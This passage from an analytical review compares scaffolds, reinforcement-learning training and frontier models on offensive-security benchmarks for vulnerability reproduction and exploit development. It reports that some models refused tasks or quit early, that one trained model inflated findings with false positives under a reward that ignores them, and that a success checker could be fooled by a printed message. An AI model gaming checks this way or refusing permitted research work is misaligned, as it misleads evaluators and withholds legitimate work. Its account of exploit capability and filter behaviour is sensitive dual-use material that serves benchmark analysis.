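Cve2PoC has the model analyse the vulnerability and plan an approach before it writes code. After a failure, the scaffold asks the model whether the code or the plan was at fault, then returns to the corresponding stage. The table compares Cve2PoC with OpenHands, a general software-development agent, and CAI, a security agent.

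| Scaffold | SecBench.js (%) | Tokens (millions) | PatchEval (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 55.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 101.3 |
| CAI | 71.6 | 96.0 | 33.9 | 98.6 |
| Cve2PoC | 82.9 | 6.1 | 54.3 | 10.0 |

Cve2PoC leads CAI by 11.3 points on SecBench.js and 20.4 on PatchEval while using at most about a tenth of the tokens, so a larger token budget does not explain its lead. Its planning stage appears to matter most. Without it, the SecBench.js score falls to 53.7%, slightly below OpenHands.

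The success check is less convincing. Cve2PoC's programs print a message to report a successful attack, and the checker looks for such messages. If the result is unclear, a language model decides. A program could print the message without carrying out the attack. Liu and colleagues do not report an error rate for the checker. When they removed the language-model judge, the score fell from 82.9% to 75.2%. The system may have lost useful feedback, or the simpler check may have rejected programs that the judge would have accepted. An independent check of the same outputs would distinguish between these explanations.

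One baseline also performed suspiciously badly. PoCGen, a tool designed for JavaScript packages, scored 7.8% in these tests, although Liu and colleagues cite a 77% success rate for it on such packages. It may have been poorly suited to the model or the test setup, and other baselines could have had similar problems. Cve2PoC's advantage also did not extend to path traversal vulnerabilities, where it succeeded on 46.2% and CAI on 71.2%.

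### Earlier gains on capture-the-flag challenges

Scaffolds had already produced large gains on InterCode-CTF in 2024. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges in the benchmark's original study. According to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Palisade Research, a scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 with interactive tools, which let a model keep a debugger or a network connection open between commands. Palisade's agent then solved 81 of 85 challenges (95%) without such tools. It wrote down its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through and had up to five attempts.

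The two scores have different denominators because Palisade excluded 15 challenges, mostly ones that needed unavailable internet resources. Counting all 15 as failures would lower Palisade's score to 81%, still above EnIGMA's. The 81 solves also came from two models, with GPT-4o choosing the commands and o1-preview writing the plan.

Palisade's other experiments include a cleaner comparison. With GPT-4o in both roles, the finished agent solved 79 of 85 challenges in up to five attempts. The same model in the basic scaffold solved 43 in up to ten attempts, so the better scaffold added 36 solves, or 42 percentage points. The finished agent had 30 turns per attempt and the basic one had 10, but this explains little of the difference, since the o1-preview version solved only four fewer challenges when limited to 10 turns.

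Memorized flags are also unlikely to explain much of the gain. When asked to submit flags without solving the challenges, the agent got nine right, most of them on easy challenges. The same model could have used any memorized flags in either scaffold.

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) raised the number of solved InterCode-CTF challenges from 39 to 73 by adding interactive tools and a search over knowledge extracted from write-ups. Their tests suggested that models had already learned most of the relevant techniques but were poor at matching them to a particular challenge. The search supplies at test time some of the knowledge that fine-tuning on solutions would store in the model's weights. In the picoCTF 2024 competition, their system ranked in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams, while the NYU CTF Bench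 scaffold ranked in the top 47.2%.

These gains were large partly because the starting scaffolds were limited. Palisade's basic agent, for example, received only the first 500 characters of each command's output and kept only five steps in memory. Current coding agents have fewer such limits, so a new scaffold improves them less. Li and colleagues ran both the base and the trained models in Claude Code, which makes the Feyospace gains somewhat more convincing.

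### Training in one scaffold and testing in another

A model trained in one scaffold may learn that scaffold's command format and way of handling long histories as well as the task itself. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, generated their training trajectories with EnIGMA's tool interface and tested the models in the related EnIGMA+. They note that the models did not necessarily use the special tools often, which would limit the benefit of practicing with those tools. Testing the base and trained models in an unrelated scaffold would show how much of the gain carries over.

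Xiaomi's team tried to prevent this dependence by training MiMo in several small scaffolds with interchangeable parts. It avoided full commercial agents because they contain many instructions that the reward does not measure. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the average score in three scaffolds not used in training (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent) rose from about 50% to 66%. The score gap between familiar and unfamiliar scaffolds also narrowed.

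This is good evidence of transfer, but DeepSWE tests software development, not security. The cybersecurity training also used varied scaffolds, so similar transfer is plausible, but the published results do not test it. The results also do not include a model trained in only one scaffold, so the benefit of variety is unmeasured even for coding.

*Mastermind* offers some evidence that gains in security tasks can transfer to another model and scaffold. Its planner was trained through GRPO with GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, and it also helped GLM 5.1 in Claude Code. However, the planner's supervised examples included Claude Code sessions, so the scaffold was not entirely new. A planner that writes only advice should also transfer more easily than a model that must issue commands in the right format.

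### A model trained together with its scaffold

depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite approach to Xiaomi's. The company trained its model dfs-mini1, based on gpt-oss-120b, together with the scaffold that would run it. The model looks for flaws in smart contracts, programs that control funds on a blockchain. It works with a context window of only 32,000 tokens and periodically summarizes its progress to make room. Writing these summaries is part of what it learns. During training, the summaries became shorter and the model took more turns.

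dfs-mini1 is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward measures how many of the known vulnerabilities in a past security audit the model finds. Because the reward does not come from running an attack, this is not execution-rewarded training as defined here, even though the model runs commands while it works. depthfirst names checking findings through working exploits as a next step.

The company reports that with eight attempts, dfs-mini1 found more vulnerabilities on EVMBench Detect, an OpenAI benchmark, than any frontier model the company evaluated, at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost. The benchmark combines the findings from all eight attempts and does not penalize false positives. During training, the model learned to report many more vulnerabilities per task, which the company acknowledges also increased false positives. Part of the gain may therefore come from more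 guesses, and the share of reports that were correct would help to measure this.

depthfirst also tested dfs-mini1 in an unfamiliar scaffold, on an internal benchmark of known vulnerabilities in other kinds of software. It describes a considerable improvement over the untrained model with one and with three attempts, but the post's text gives no scores. If the result holds up, some of what the model learned does not depend on its original scaffold. Publishing scores for gpt-oss-120b and dfs-mini1 in both scaffolds would show how much.

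## Comparing trained models with frontier models

A developer can use a more capable general model instead of training a model or improving its scaffold. Papers on trained open models therefore often compare them with frontier models, the most capable general models at the time. The result depends on which frontier models the researchers choose, how they run them, and how closely the test resembles the training.

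### The models that CTF-Dojo claims to rival

Zhuo and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that their trained 32B model "rivals frontier models like DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Gemini-2.5-Flash". Neither was the strongest model available. DeepSeek-V3-0324 dated from March, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the cheaper alternative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that month. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was also one of the trained model's two teachers. Matching it is a real achievement for a much smaller model, but it mainly shows that the distillation worked.

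The same study contains a harder comparison, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. The last row below weights all 323 challenges equally.

| Test set | Trained Qwen3-32B (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| Cybench | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| All challenges | 31.9 | 39.0 |

The trained model nearly matches Claude on the high-school-level challenges. On the other two sets combined, it solves 27 challenges and Claude solves 47.

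Newer models have since far surpassed these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on Cybench, though with ten attempts. Before security training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved twice the share of NYU CTF Bench that the trained CTF-Dojo model did, although it had a newer scaffold. A claim that a trained model rivals frontier models should therefore name those models and give the date of the comparison.

### What the harder security tests require

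*MiMo-V2.6* claims performance comparable to frontier models in various domains. Its security comparison relies on three public benchmarks that are harder than CyberGym.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model starts with | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | Information from a disclosed bug report | A PoC that triggers the bug |
| ExploitBench | 41 | A description of the bug and the developers' patch | As many of 16 exploitation checkpoints as possible |
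| ExploitGym | 898 | A working PoC and a description | An exploit that runs unauthorized code |

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to MiMo's training, because it also tests crash reproduction. It uses bugs in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The model writes a program that drives this software into a faulty state, whereas in CyberGym it usually builds an input file for a fuzz harness. A language model then judges whether the PoC triggers the intended bug, based on how the PoC behaves on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software. In the researchers' validation, 99.1% of the PoCs that the judge accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones.

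*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that triggers a vulnerability, which is where CyberGym's tasks end, and asks for a working exploit. The environment holds a newly generated flag that the model can obtain only by running code with privileges it should not have. The tasks cover 520 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, mostly from CyberGym's collection, along with 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Not every memory error leads to a working exploit, so some tasks may be impossible and the highest achievable score is unknown.

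A captured flag counts only if a language-model judge confirms that the exploit used the supplied vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but received credit for 120, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and received credit for 157. Many of the rejected exploits used other vulnerabilities that the models had found themselves. The stricter score suits a test of one vulnerability, but it understates the models' overall ability to break into the software.

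*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit through 16 checkpoints. Two cover reaching the code that the patch changed, and three cover triggering the bug. Four require limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a region that confines the damage from a bug. The remaining seven involve access outside the sandbox or control of the program. Automatic checks verify each checkpoint, and V8's standard defences stay on.

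### MiMo's scores beside the frontier

Xiaomi's team reports the following scores, in percent. The frontier models date from mid-2026, and newer ones have appeared since.

| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, as corrected by Xiaomi | 94.0 | 95.1 | – | – | – |
| SEC-bench Pro | 66.3 | 47.5 | – | – | 79.1 |
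| ExploitBench | 47.9 | 25.3 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 17.8 | 6.0 | 22.1 | 28.4 | 30.3 |

Xiaomi reports no frontier-model scores to compare with MiMo's on CyberGym or on its in-house security test, although it did run Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its in-house coding test.

On the other three benchmarks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro trails every frontier model with a reported score. Its smallest gap is on ExploitGym, where it trails Claude Opus 5 by 4.3 points, slightly more than the margin of error for two separate samples of 898 tasks. It trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 12.5 points on ExploitGym and 12.8 points on SEC-bench Pro, both well beyond the margin of error.

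The claim of comparable performance is better supported outside security. On DeepSWE, the software development benchmark, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 71.9, and the three frontier models score between 70.0 and 74.0. On AutomationBench, the test of office workflows, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores higher than all three.

The ExploitBench gap may also matter more than it appears from the percentages. *MiMo-V2.6* does not define its ExploitBench score, which is most naturally read as the share of checkpoints passed. Nine of the 16 checkpoints, or 56%, come before any escape from the sandbox. A model could therefore score 47.9% without escaping, but a score of 70% or more requires escapes on at least some bugs. Publishing the results for each level would show whether MiMo-V2.6-Pro has escaped the sandbox.

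### Near the ceiling on one test and far below it on others

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 94.0% on CyberGym and 17.8% on ExploitGym. Most of this drop is probably due to the difficulty of ExploitGym's tasks, rather than to the model having learned little beyond its training task, because other models' scores also fall steeply between the two tests. In the *Mastermind* experiments, GLM 5.1 solved 54.5% of 200 CyberGym tasks within eight attempts, but only 4 of 898 ExploitGym tasks (0.4%) in one attempt at each. GPT-5.5 fell from 63.0% to 13.4% under the same conditions.

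Comparing MiMo with another model on the same tests partly removes the effect of difficulty. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score is 84% of GPT-5.6 Sol's on SEC-bench Pro, 61% on ExploitBench and 59% on ExploitGym. MiMo comes closest to GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark that most resembles its training, as one would expect if the training was narrow. The same pattern could appear if MiMo were weaker overall, because it would fall further behind as tasks became harder. MiMo's coding results count against that explanation, because it slightly outscores GPT-5.6 Sol (26.5% to 25.0%) on ProgramBench, a hard benchmark where models must reconstruct a whole program and none in Xiaomi's table scores above 37%.

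The security gap is therefore more likely to have a specific cause. MiMo's training may have focused too much on crashes, or the frontier models may have had more training in exploitation. Even a very small model can do well on the task it was trained for. PrivEsc-LLM came within seven points of Claude Opus 4.7 at gaining root access.

Of the two MiMo models, Flash scores slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym but solves only a third as many ExploitGym tasks. A near-ceiling score on crash reproduction is evidently a poor guide to how well a model can develop exploits.

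Even so, MiMo improved on more than crash reproduction. The previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 16.6% on ExploitBench and 0.2% on ExploitGym, or about two tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Pro solves about 160 ExploitGym tasks, although crash reproduction was the only type of security task in its reinforcement learning stage. Xiaomi's team regards crash reproduction as a foundation for exploit development, which would explain some transfer. General improvements between the two generations could also explain the gain.

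Overlap with the training data is a weaker explanation for the difference between the scores. It could raise MiMo's CyberGym score, but most of ExploitGym's ordinary programs come from the same source, OSS-Fuzz, so overlap should raise its score there too. SEC-bench Pro takes its bugs from browser bug trackers and kernel reports instead. MiMo's 66.3% on that benchmark is good evidence that its skill extends beyond OSS-Fuzz bugs, although its pretraining data may have included descriptions of some of the bugs tested.

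Separate ExploitGym scores for ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel would test this further. If MiMo scored close to frontier models only on ordinary programs, familiarity with OSS-Fuzz projects would be a likely reason.

### Refusals and safety filters

A frontier model may fail a security test because safety filters block it. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments under programmes that give approved researchers access without the usual filters, and GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, it made no progress towards an exploit on any task. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked it before its first command. An ordinary customer would therefore have measured a score of zero.

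Removing the filters does not remove refusals that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a vulnerability impossible to exploit. Some of these judgments may have been correct, but its lower score probably also reflects less persistence.

*MiMo-V2.6* does not state whether safety filters were active for the frontier models it uses as comparisons. Those models' scores show that any filters did not block everything. If filters or refusals stopped some attempts, the frontier models' real lead over MiMo is larger than the table suggests. But the filtered score is the relevant one for a defender with only ordinary access, who may find an open model more useful despite its lower ability.

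### Budgets, scaffolds and defences

Time limits affect models differently. With up to six hours per ExploitGym task, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The standard two-hour limit therefore understates the stronger model's lead. On SEC-bench Pro, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it completed.

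Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns to 300 instead, because a time limit penalizes a model whose provider is slow. Under this limit, an average run still cost $204 with Claude Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $6.49 with GLM 5.1. For the price of one Mythos run, a user could make about 31 runs with GLM 5.1, so a comparison at equal cost would be more favourable to cheap open models. It might not change the result at the highest levels, since none of GLM 5.1's runs got beyond the sandbox.

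Xiaomi's team set every frontier model to its highest reasoning effort. This may help those models, but more reasoning also takes more time, so it could lower their scores under a strict time limit. The evaluation settings in *MiMo-V2.6* do not include time limits or scaffold names for the security tests.

Changing the scaffold can reverse how two models rank. In ExploitBench's plain scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 16 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 13. When the scaffold sent reminders to submit work and keep going, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 bugs and Gemini fell to 8. Gemini also had about three times as many connection failures with reminders, and these failures ended some runs early. GPT-5.5 reached 20 bugs in Codex, its developer's scaffold, at about a fifth of the plain scaffold's cost per run.

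*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) compares ExploitBench runs that end when the model stops with runs that continue from a summary of the earlier work. A model that stops early can look less capable than it is, so a fair comparison needs the same stopping rule for every model.

The main ExploitGym results come from programs with standard defences turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned them on and repeated only the successful tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Mythos still solved more tasks overall, but GPT-5.5 solved more kernel tasks, eight to Mythos's three. ExploitGym scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same defence settings.

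A comparison with frontier models also cannot isolate the effect of security training, because their developers may have worked on security skills too, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI has adopted SEC-bench Pro to evaluate its newest models, but this does not mean that OpenAI trained them on similar tasks. The comparison does show buyers which finished model performs better.

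### How far behind the frontier

MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 66.3% of SEC-bench Pro, compared with 58% for Codex with GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, MiMo solved 17.8% of the tasks, almost the same as Claude Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 tasks) and more than GPT-5.5's 13.4% (120 tasks). The ExploitGym results for the two frontier models appeared in May 2026, and Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 four months later, in September.

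ExploitBench fits this pattern. Lee and Brumley report how many bugs each model reached at every level. Even if GPT-5.5 passed every checkpoint in each level it reached, its total would be at most 41%, compared with MiMo's 47.9%. On all three benchmarks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro appears to be ahead of GPT-5.5 and behind GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That would put MiMo a few months behind the frontier.

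The estimate holds only if Xiaomi used the same tasks and success rules as the original studies. If Xiaomi counted every captured flag in MiMo's ExploitGym score, the comparable score for GPT-5.5 is 23.4%, which is still higher than MiMo's.

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimate predates MiMo-V2.6 but suggests a similar lag for it. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. For example, the reported ExploitGym score rose from 13.4% for GPT-5.5 to 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

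### Small open models without security training

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* tested 12 versions of Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks, using a single graphics card and no added security training. The models succeeded in 85.2% of runs on the six easier tasks, and even the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, solved most of them. On the four hardest tasks, the models succeeded in 18.8% of runs (27 of 144).

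The easier tasks therefore do little to separate strong models from weak ones. For two of them, even an empty file triggers the crash. Across the ten tasks, success was lower on those with larger reference PoCs, probably because a larger file has to meet more requirements before it reaches the faulty code. A benchmark with many easy tasks can make a small open model seem nearly as capable as frontier models, so scores on the hardest tasks are more informative.

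No model with fewer than 27 billion parameters succeeded on the four hardest tasks. Among the 27-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5 succeeded in one of 12 runs and Qwen3.6 in four. Qwen3.8 succeeded in four or eight, depending on its numerical precision. With so few runs, the difference between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 could be due to chance.

The failures suggest that training on crashes might improve a model's ability to build valid files. In almost every run the researchers examined, including failed runs, the model named the right function and cause. The models more often went wrong in building a valid file. On one task, 13 of 36 runs never produced the correct file signature, the opening bytes that identify a format, and all 13 failed. A reward for crashes directly favours attempts that get such details right, which may be why MiMo's crash score rose so far without a matching rise in exploit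 development.

The study did not test a frontier model, so it does not measure the gap directly. The benchmark's developers chose the ten tasks to include some that frontier agents usually solved and some that they rarely did, but those agents are now out of date. Running a current frontier model three times on each of the four hardest tasks, with the same scaffold and time limit, would take only 12 runs and would be enough to detect a very large gap, though not a small one.
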